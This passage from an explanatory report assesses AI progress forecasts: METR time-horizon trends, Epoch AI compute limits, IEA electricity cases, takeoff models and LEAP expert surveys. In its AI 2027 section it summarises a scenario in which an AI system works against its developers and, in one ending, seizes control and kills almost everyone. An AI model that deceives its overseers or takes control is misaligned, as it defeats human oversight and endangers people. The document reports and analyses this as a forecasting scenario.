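### Whether the doublings are getting shorter

In principle, one could estimate $r$ from past data instead of choosing it arbitrarily. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025), a LessWrong post, gave doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Under the rule that the doubling time shrinks by $1-r$ days for each day that passes, the latest drop of 50 days over roughly a year implies an $r$ of about 0.86, a slightly stronger acceleration than the OECD assumed.

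But a change of test can produce an apparent acceleration nearly as large. When METR moved to its larger task suite, its estimate of the doubling time for the same period, from 2023 on, fell from 165 days to 131. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

Individual measurements are also noisy. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.7 doublings, or more than two years of progress at the OECD's pace. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had few tasks left that could help set an upper limit. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

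There is also evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research, which could push $r$ below 1. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research and published its findings in November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

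This makes an $r$ below 1 more credible than it was when Hobbs and colleagues wrote. The evidence isn't conclusive, because it covers one company and uses an index rather than task lengths. A single step up in speed is also consistent with a shorter $d$ and $r = 1$. The two explanations look alike over one year, but by 2030 the shorter $d$ gives a long horizon, while an $r$ below 1 may give an infinite one.

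### Beyond software

Everything so far concerns software, where the data are best. Hobbs and colleagues ran the same extrapolation for six other kinds of task, using fewer measurements. The starting values below and the projections for mid-2030 are all 50% horizons.

| Task | Starting horizon | Doubling time | "Slows" | "Continues" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | over 1 month | 1 month |
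| Mathematics problems | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 17 days | over 1 month |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 2 days | 24 days |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 hours | over 1 month |
| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Autonomous driving | 93 minutes | 20 months | 10 hours | 1 day |

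The doubling times differ by a factor of eight, so there is no single rate of AI progress to extend. Some of the results are hard to believe. Computer use starts with a horizon 76 times shorter than software engineering's, but catches up by mid-2030 because its doubling time is shorter. Driving reaches a horizon of only one day, even in "Progress Accelerates". The entries for scientific questions probably contain an error, because they show longer tasks under slower progress than under continued progress. At the stated doubling time, the horizon for scientific questions would pass one month within about 15 months.

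The horizons for some question-and-answer benchmarks may mean little. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that on some benchmarks a model's accuracy hardly depends on how long a question takes a human. The fitted 50% horizon is then mostly noise, and so is any doubling time calculated from it.

The same study gives a doubling time of 373 days across a broader mix of subjects, about twice the 182 days it cites for METR's tasks. At a constant 373 days, 26 minutes would grow to only about 12 hours by mid-2030, the same as in "Progress Slows". But the models had to answer without writing out intermediate reasoning, whereas agents normally write it out. The figure therefore suggests that test conditions matter a lot, and it is a poor replacement for $d$.

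Even within software, equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data, and their model better predicted success on tasks not used to fit it. They found that difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take a human between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

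Hobbs and colleagues put the 80% horizon at 2 minutes for GPT-4o and 26 minutes for GPT-5, so almost all of that rise took place on the flat stretch. The OECD's projected doublings begin near the end of that stretch and could be harder than the ones just before them. But Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and METR's later estimates of many hours show growth continuing well past 30 minutes.

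### From test tasks to real work

A computer can score every task in METR's original suite. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds other differences from ordinary work, which METR itself had listed. The tasks involve no coordination with other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong for well-specified programming, but it is a fair objection to applying software horizons to most professional work.

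Kinniment and colleagues responded to this gap by adding more open-ended tasks. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the horizon on checkable tasks could keep doubling while performance on tasks that need judgement follows a different trend, or one that nobody has measured well enough to extend.

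Company data give a rough idea of how different that curve might be. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

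Fitting METR's type of curve through the midpoints of those two bands gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This horizon doubles every five months, faster than the OECD assumes, but it is far shorter than on METR's tests. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because success rates rose proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattened the fitted curve. These estimates are weak because each curve is fitted to only two points, and both 80% values lie well outside the measured range.

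In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reaches a similar conclusion from OpenAI's internal data. He finds that the 80% horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Hobbs and colleagues assume that the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate. That held for METR's software tasks, but if Naam is right, it doesn't hold for real research. In that case, a planner who needs reliable systems should use a longer doubling time than one who can check and discard failed attempts.

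Hobbs and colleagues warn that limits such as energy supply could make continued growth at the same rate less likely after 2030. But none of their four curves includes compute as an input, so a slowdown in compute would change the curves only if someone chose a different $d$ or $r$.

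## Sets built from compute projections and simulation models

Compute affects a scenario set only if the builder starts from it, so some research groups project the inputs to AI development, such as chips, electricity and data, and work out the largest training run those inputs allow. Others also simulate how AI would change its own development by doing research. The rule that converts compute into capability is usually the weakest part of both approaches.

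### How large a training run could be in 2030

By 2024, the compute used to train leading models had been growing about fourfold a year. If that continued, the largest run of 2030 would use about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as OpenAI's GPT-4. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models, chips and data centres, published a study of whether such a run would be possible, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024). In it, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues calculated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow.

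| Constraint | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1–5 GW | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power, linked US data centres | 2–45 GW | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Processing and communication delays | not applicable | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

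The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit for AI hardware. Tokens are the short pieces that developers split text and other data into.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on 16,000 H100s that needed 27 megawatts. A run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as efficient, simpler number formats to double that gain, and training to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, leaving about 200 times 27 megawatts, or roughly 6 gigawatts.

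To estimate supply, Epoch AI assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow 15% a year, from 40 GW to 90 GW, and that other uses would take 60 GW. If one company held a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into a single run, the run would have 8 GW. The margin is thin, because with growth of 10% a year, the bottom of the range Epoch AI considered achievable, the run would have only about 3 GW. The need may also be greater. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a later Epoch AI projection that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would require 9 GW.

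Text alone would not be enough to reach the full $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP either. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens, roughly 30 times the largest training sets of 2024. Developers get the most from their compute by increasing data and parameters in proportion, so 30 times the data allows about 900 times the compute, or $8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. To go beyond that, they would need images and video or data generated by AI.

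Delays set the highest ceiling on the size of a training run. A model learns from its data in batches, one after another. Each batch takes a minimum time to pass through the model's layers and between chips, so a nine-month run can process only a limited number of batches.

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. They did not try to determine whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars it would cost. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, put the largest run of 2030 at about $10^{29}$ FLOP. It listed investor sentiment, regulation, supply bottlenecks and the automation of research as the most credible reasons the trend might not hold.

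The follow-up also contains a limit that applies soon after 2030. Frontier training compute was growing by a factor of 4–5 a year, but the total stock of AI chips was growing by a factor of only 2.3. A frontier run used about 2.5% of the stock while it lasted. At those growth rates, a single run would need every AI chip in the world after five to seven years.

Current figures are still close to the trend. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* put growth in training compute at fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. The computing power of newly sold chips has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Training compute would have to grow only threefold a year from that model's release in July 2025 to reach $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the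 end of 2030. If no run has used more compute than Grok 4's by late 2026, it would have to grow more than fourfold a year from then on.

Construction plans give a further check, because a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build and much of what will open by 2028 is already visible. The 2024 study estimated that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP needs almost 20 million H100-equivalents. The largest site in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1.5 million. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, but the largest site on its list of planned sites reaches only 3.7 million by January 2028. Growth to that level from the 1.1 million expected at Colossus 2 in July 2026 implies a doubling time of about ten months. At that slower pace, one site would still reach 20 million in the first half of 2030.

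Builders can turn a compute projection into a scenario set by varying its inputs. For example, Epoch AI projected how many models would exceed given amounts of training compute, which matters for laws with compute thresholds. It built conservative, median and aggressive scenarios by changing investment in the largest training run, the number of models released each year, and the number of models close in size to the largest.

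### The IEA's electricity cases

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on energy, projects electricity use for all data centres. Its *Energy demand from AI* (2025) estimates that they used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. In the Base Case, consumption reaches 945 TWh in 2030. Three other cases use different assumptions, and the four projections differ most in 2035.

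| Case | Main assumptions | Electricity in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster AI adoption, stronger supply chains, more flexible siting and power supply | over 1,700 TWh |
| Base | Industry projections for server shipments, allowing for limits on supply | about 1,200 TWh |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for AI, with faster gains in software, hardware and buildings | about 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower AI adoption, local bottlenecks, tight supply chains | about 700 TWh |

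These scenarios are for planning power stations and grids, which take much longer to build than data centres. They are a poor guide to how capable AI becomes. The High Efficiency case uses nearly a fifth less electricity than the Base Case but supplies the same amount of AI, so a planner who ranked the cases by electricity use would wrongly conclude that it supplies less.

The central projection barely changed in 2026. In the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, consumption rises from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The agency now considers very fast growth before 2030 less likely, because chips, memory and grid connections are scarce, but sees a chance of higher demand afterwards. *The IEA Weighs in*, by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, describes the cut to the near-term Lift-Off case as the only significant revision. Later in the year, the agency's *World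 Energy Outlook* projected 1,000 TWh for 2030 in its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

The IEA's revised projection implies that growth in AI compute will slow before 2030 unless chip efficiency improves much faster than it has. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, but the IEA expects it only to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is about 25% a year. The 2024 scaling study found that computing speed per watt had improved 1.28-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in AI compute of about 1.6-fold a year, well below the recent 2.5-fold growth in newly sold capacity.

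### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how much such a slowdown would delay AI capability. Their model has two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

$Y$ is METR's 50% time horizon and $C$ is training compute. $A$ measures software efficiency, so $A = 2$ means that developers can do with a given amount of compute what once took twice as much. The product $AC$ is called effective compute. In the equation for software progress, $E$ is the compute used for experiments. A positive $\beta$ means that improvements get harder to find as software gets better, and $\lambda$ sets the benefit of extra experiments.

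If $E$ keeps growing at a steady rate, the growth rate of $A$ settles at $\lambda/\beta$ times that of $E$. Suppose training and experimental compute both grow at a rate $g$. The horizon then grows at

$$\gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g,$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that $\gamma$ was constant too. The researchers estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45, and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$, so the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the horizon. These are logarithmic rates, so half of fourfold growth a year is twofold.

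Whitfill and colleagues tested whether $\gamma$ is constant by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted the results well ($R^2$ of 0.91, or 0.95 after a correction for how efficiently each model used its compute). But the test covered only two families, most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the curve flattened somewhat at the top.

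The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information. Projected spending stays near the historical trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. The 50% horizon would reach one month in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continued. The 80% horizon would reach one month seven years later than on the old trend.

A slowdown delays high-reliability milestones longer because more doublings remain when it begins. In August 2025, GPT-5's time horizons were 137 minutes at 50% reliability and 26 minutes at 80%. If the doubling time rose from 7 months to 14 at the end of 2027, the horizons would double four times before the slowdown. Reaching a horizon of one working month would then take 2.2 more doublings at 50% and 4.6 at 80%, so the slowdown would delay it by 15 months and 32 months respectively. A compute slowdown therefore affects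 planners who need reliable AI more than those who can tolerate failures.

The delay would also grow if extra compute brought diminishing returns. When the researchers allowed $\gamma$ to fall as compute rose, the delay to a one-week horizon at 50% grew from two years to seven.

Events since 2024 fit the model less well. METR estimates a doubling time of 89 days for that period, compared with the original 207 days, which makes progress 2.3 times as fast. Under strict proportionality, compute growth would have had to rise from fourfold to about 25-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts growth in compute spending at only fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The mismatch probably arose in part because developers learned to use inference compute, which the model leaves out. Such a burst of progress doesn't make compute irrelevant, but it means the relationship fitted to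 2019–2025 can shift.

The slowdown is also uncertain. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's internal forecast could mean its data-centre capacity grows 2.5-fold a year until 2027, after threefold growth from 2023 to 2025. The leading companies can outgrow the industry for some time because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025.

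The most important assumption is that experiments, rather than researchers, limit software progress. This rules out AI improving its own software at an ever faster rate without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version with human researchers, in which halving compute growth reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Using AI systems as researchers would change the result much more. Kwa and colleagues expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, and thought it would shorten the time from there to a one-month horizon.

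### Feedback from AI to research

The model in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on biological anchors, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had no such feedback. Cotra asked when someone could afford to train a transformative system, meaning one with an effect comparable to the Industrial Revolution. She used six biological anchors to estimate the compute required. The lowest was the roughly $10^{24}$ operations a brain performs in 30 years, at about $10^{15}$ a second, and the highest was the roughly $10^{41}$ it took to evolve the nervous system. Most of the four in between were based on the size of a neural network comparable to the brain and the data needed to train it.

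Other inputs were the price of computation, how fast algorithmic progress reduced the amount required, and how much a developer would pay. Each anchor, combined with a set of growth rates, gave a date. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found them and reached a median of around 2050. The range matters more than the median, because the lowest and highest anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that would take 24 years to close even at today's growth rate of fivefold a year.

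Adding feedback takes only one more assumption. The version of the software equation with researchers is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,A^{1-\beta}\left(E^{1-\alpha}L^{\alpha}\right)^{\lambda},$$

where $L$ is research labour, $\alpha$ is its weight relative to experimental compute, and $k$ sets the overall speed. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount of labour rises in proportion to $A$, because more efficient software lets developers run more copies on the same chips. Hold $E$ constant and set $\beta$ to 1 for simplicity. The equation becomes

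$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{s}, \qquad s = \alpha\lambda.$$

When $s$ is above 1, each doubling of software efficiency comes faster than the last, but when $s$ is below 1, progress slows because each doubling adds too little research to offset the growing difficulty of the next.

The table shows the equation's results starting from $A = 1$, with $k = 1.265$ a year to match Whitfill and colleagues' estimate that software efficiency has recently improved about 3.5-fold a year. The first column uses the values they cite for OpenAI, $\alpha = 0.67$ and $\lambda/\beta = 0.95$. The second uses $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 1.5$, chosen only to put $s$ above 1.

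| Years | Software efficiency, $s = 0.64$ | Software efficiency, $s = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 34 |
| 3 | 11 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 18 | infinite |

After a year the paths differ by a factor of 1.5, and their growth rates are hard to tell apart in noisy data. Before the end of the fourth year, one path becomes infinite. No real system can do that, so the equation must fail at some point, but it doesn't show where.

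Even when $s$ is below 1, feedback multiplies the effect of continued compute growth on software progress by $1/(1-s)$, or about 2.8 in the first case. A planner can therefore expect AI research to speed up software progress without expecting an explosion.

The equation also assumes that plentiful labour can always make up for scarce compute. If a laboratory has a million AI researchers waiting for the same chips, adding another million may achieve almost nothing. Simulation models often include a parameter for how easily one input can replace another, and a low value can prevent runaway growth.

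Tom Davidson's takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy in 2023, added feedback to Cotra's approach. In the model, AI gradually automates tasks in the economy and in hardware and software research. More automation increases output and encourages investment, which pays for more compute. Davidson's best guess was that training an AI able to do every cognitive task would take $10^{36}$ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that an AI able to do 20% of these tasks would need 10,000 times less effective compute. Going from 20% to 100% took about three years in his central case.

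The 10,000-fold gap accounts for much of that result. Training compute now grows fivefold a year and software efficiency 3.5-fold. At those rates, effective compute grows 10,000-fold in a little over three years without any feedback. A smaller gap or stronger returns to research can shorten the transition to months, while a larger gap can stretch it over a decade. Users can change these parameters online to generate other trajectories.

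*GATE* (2025), also from Epoch AI, puts more emphasis on the economy. It combines a model of how compute produces AI, a framework for automating tasks, and a model of economic growth. As AI automates more work, output rises and some of the gains pay for more compute and research. The model calculates investment instead of having the user supply a trend, although adjustment costs limit how fast investment can rise. According to Epoch AI, if a large enough training run could automate all work, the optimal level of AI investment would quickly rise to more than 10% of world GDP. Companies and governments may invest an amount very different from the optimal one, so a *GATE* trajectory is more a description of optimal investment under the model's assumptions than a forecast.

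### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, used similar models to support a single detailed story, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean wrote it one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next, and tested the plot in tabletop exercises and with outside reviewers.

Separate research supplements covered compute, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. The compute forecast projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow 2.25-fold a year, reaching the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. The timelines forecast estimated when AI would match the best human programmers at AI research, a milestone called the superhuman coder. One of its two main methods extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. The other extrapolated scores on a benchmark of research engineering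 tasks, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work.

In the takeoff forecast, the team estimated how long people would need to reach each further milestone without AI help, then divided that time by how much AI sped up research at that stage. They assumed a fivefold speed-up from superhuman coders, so four years of progress at the human pace would take under ten months. The assumed speed-up rose as the systems improved.

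In the story, an American company called OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder in early 2027 and then hands more and more of its research to AI. By the autumn, staff find evidence that their latest system is working against them. The story has two endings, which depend on how a committee decides to respond. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and AI eventually takes control and kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, it switches to systems that are easier to monitor, and humans keep control, although few of them hold much power.

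The set's two endings follow from different choices at one decision, and the pace of progress before that decision is the same in both. They can help readers think about oversight during a rapid takeoff, but not about a future in which compute growth slows or automated research falls short of expectations. The story also doesn't show that the models behind it gave wide ranges of dates, or that several of its writers had medians later than 2027.

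### The dispute over the timelines model

In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the timelines model. In some of its simulations, the time-horizon method made each doubling of the horizon take 10% less time than the one before, as the OECD does in "Progress Accelerates", so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. Titotal's central complaint was that this choice largely determined the early dates and that the team had given little reason for it.

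The OECD's accelerating curve has the same form, and its formula confirms Titotal's claim that the starting measurement has little influence on a curve of this shape. With a first doubling of 7 months, an AI that starts with a horizon of 26 minutes reaches a horizon of one working month after 42 months. An AI that starts at one second, a horizon about 1,500 times shorter, takes 61 months, which is only 19 months longer. If the doubling time stayed at 7 months, the gap would be more than six years.

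Titotal also objected that the curve didn't match earlier data well, and that several other curves fitted the recent points about equally well but gave very different dates. Titotal also criticized the model's assumption that AI assistance speeds up research as AI improves, because applying it to earlier years implied slower progress than the records showed.

Lifland, replying for the team, accepted several criticisms, corrected errors in the supplement and its code, and defended the accelerating curve. His main argument was that an AI able to do any task a person can do has no maximum task length. If such an AI arrives, its horizon must become infinite at a finite date, and a constant doubling time can never produce that. He also pointed out that the team's forecasts drew on judgement as well as the model, and that people making decisions need some estimate even when there is little evidence.

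Kwa and colleagues agree that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon in this sense. But the argument shows only that the curve must eventually bend if such a system arrives, not that the bend has already begun or that each doubling should be 10% shorter. Horizons could double at a steady rate for years and then rise sharply near the end. The two paths reach the same endpoint at different dates, and the model was supposed to estimate the date.

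In December 2025 the project replaced the timelines and takeoff models with one combined simulation, whose dates it has since revised. The simulation takes forecasts of compute and research staff as inputs. Its horizons depend on effective compute instead of the calendar, so a slowdown in compute now delays the result. In the first stage, AI takes over coding, which lets a laboratory run more experiments until it runs out of compute for them. AI then improves at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, and so gets more from each one. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, much as the outcome of the simpler equation depends on $s$.

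The AI Futures Project runs the model many times with different parameter values to produce a family of trajectories, and visitors to its website can choose their own values. One parameter still sets whether each doubling of the horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. This assumption is disputed, and the new model makes it easier to change, but the parameter's value remains largely a matter of judgement.

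## Surveys that attach probabilities to scenarios

The UK and OECD sets do not give the likelihood of each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asks a standing panel called LEAP for likelihoods of this kind. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report that the panel has 339 experts, who receive a new survey each month. They include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy researchers. The institute gives the same surveys to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Most of these superforecasters finished a year in the top 2% of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

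### Three scenarios for 2030

The first wave, in the summer of 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. These are the main differences:

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | AI handles about half of those that take a person 8 hours | AI handles almost all that take up to 5 days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
| Research | Good literature reviews, but people make nearly all breakthroughs | Automated labs with human assistants make fast, incremental advances | Years of research take days, weeks or months |
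| Customer service | AI resolves most complaints alongside a human team | AI can replace nearly the whole team | No human does the job better |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels that publishers would accept with normal editing | Novels that could win a major prize |
| Cars | No car drives itself everywhere | Robotaxis go anywhere a human driver can | They are also 99.9% safer than human drivers |
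| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do so in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing too |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. A capability counts only if running the system costs no more than a professional's 2025 pay for the same time. The system must also be reliable, which usually means at least as reliable as people who do the work for a living.

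### How the groups answered

Murphy and colleagues report these results for the rapid scenario:

| Group | Average answer | Middle half of answers | Top tenth of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 14% | 5–19% | 35% or more |
| Experts | 23% | 10–30% | 50% or more |
| Public | 26% | 12–35% | 50% or more |

On average, the experts gave slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. All three groups gave moderate progress the highest share. The experts' answers differed more from one another than their average did from the superforecasters'. A quarter of the experts answered 10% or less and another quarter 30% or more, while the two averages were nine points apart.

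Some of that disagreement was about how to interpret the scenario descriptions. One panellist reasoned that if METR's trend in time horizons held until 2030, AI would complete software tasks that take people weeks or months, and called this the moderate scenario. Another cited the same trend as a reason to expect the rapid scenario. A third called the rapid scenario "unhinged". Two people can therefore expect the same AI systems in 2030 and still assign different probabilities to the scenarios.

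### What the 23% measures

The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for progress so far. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal points out that this is different from asking how likely each scenario is, and that the first version of the report presented the answers as if they were probabilities.

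To see how far apart the two can be, let $p$ be an expert's probability of rapid progress. Let $a$ be the share of the panel the expert thinks would choose "rapid" if it happened, and $b$ the share who would choose it anyway if it didn't. The share the expert should expect is

$$s = pa + (1-p)b.$$

Suppose $p$ is 23%, $a$ is 85% and $b$ is 20%. Then $s$ is about 35%, so an expert who reasons correctly gives an answer 12 percentage points above their own probability. With the same $a$ and $b$, an answer of 23% implies that the expert's own probability is less than 5%. The answer is certain to equal the expert's probability only if the expert is sure that the whole panel will judge correctly, so that $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.

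Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a survey. One superforecaster said he had misread the question, and titotal suspects that many others did too. If so, the 23% figure is an average of answers to at least two different questions.

The institute corrected the wording but defended asking how the panel would vote. It can check the panel's vote in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. It also trusts the panel's judgement more than any one member's. It said the error had little effect on the report's main findings. Titotal agrees that some questions should be scoreable, but would also ask each expert directly for a probability, which would add one question to the survey and remove the ambiguity.

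A later result gives another reason not to read 23% as the chance of the rapid scenario as written. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming the panellists do reach that agreement, the median expert gave a 25% chance that they would do so by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039, slightly less than the 23% for rapid progress by 2030.

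The definitions differ, and one figure comes from medians while the other is an average. But the rapid scenario is also very demanding, with AI that runs companies as well as highly competent chief executives do. Apart from misreading, the most likely explanation is the phrase "best match", because a world well beyond the moderate scenario could count as rapid without matching the whole description.

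The slow scenario has the opposite problem. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the wording error, argues in a comment on titotal's post that it already assumes a lot of progress, especially in household robots. Anyone who expects less still has to choose "slow". The 28% therefore covers both a plateau and substantial improvement, although Murphy and colleagues summarize it as the chance that progress levels off close to current capabilities. Planners can't use this question to get the probability of a scenario like the OECD's "Progress Stalls".

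### Changes between waves

Wave 8 ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1. That question was about AI's effect on society by 2040, so after Wave 8 there was still only one set of answers on the 2030 scenarios.

The 2040 question uses a scale from the writer Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is one of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is one of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 changes the fate of the planet. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered both times moved up, but not far:

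| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

These averages compare the same people, so a change in membership can't explain the rise. The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed much of the gap between them. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%, but the probability that experts as a whole gave to level 9 or above rose only from 32% to 35%. Among participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much.

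In later waves, the institute has used scenarios as conditions, asking what would happen if AI progressed at a given speed. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked for forecasts of many risks under specific progress scenarios. Wave 10 covered benefits, and the forecasts in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* include a ten-year rise in life expectancy with rapid progress.

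*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used a similar approach for the US economy. It surveyed 401 ordinary Americans, 69 economists, 52 people who work in the AI industry or on AI policy, and 38 forecasters with strong records (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). They answered between October 2025 and February 2026.

Conditional questions separate disagreement about how likely a scenario is from disagreement about its effects. Suppose two economists both expect growth of 6% a year with rapid AI progress and 2% without it, but one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%. Their overall forecasts are 3.6% and 2.4%. Someone who saw only those forecasts might think the economists disagreed about how AI affects the economy. With the conditional answers, a finance ministry can combine the growth rates they agree on with its own probability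 of rapid progress.

### The OECD's nine interviews

Hobbs and colleagues consulted far fewer people. None of their nine outside experts was listed as working for an AI company; eight worked at universities and the ninth, Jonas Sandbrink, at the UK's AI Security Institute. Most leaned towards the middle two scenarios but didn't rule out the others. They had little confidence in their ability to predict how fast AI would progress, because it was changing quickly and they didn't know whether the causes of recent gains would continue to work.

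Nine experts are too few to show how common a view is. If one expert in five held some opinion, a random sample of nine would miss it about 13% of the time. But an interviewer can ask an expert to explain an answer or to say what evidence would change it. The OECD used the interviews to check whether its scenarios covered a wide enough range, and a small, varied group can help with that. Readers still can't tell whether an expert who "expected" the middle two scenarios gave them a combined probability of 55% or 95%.

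### The argument over probabilities

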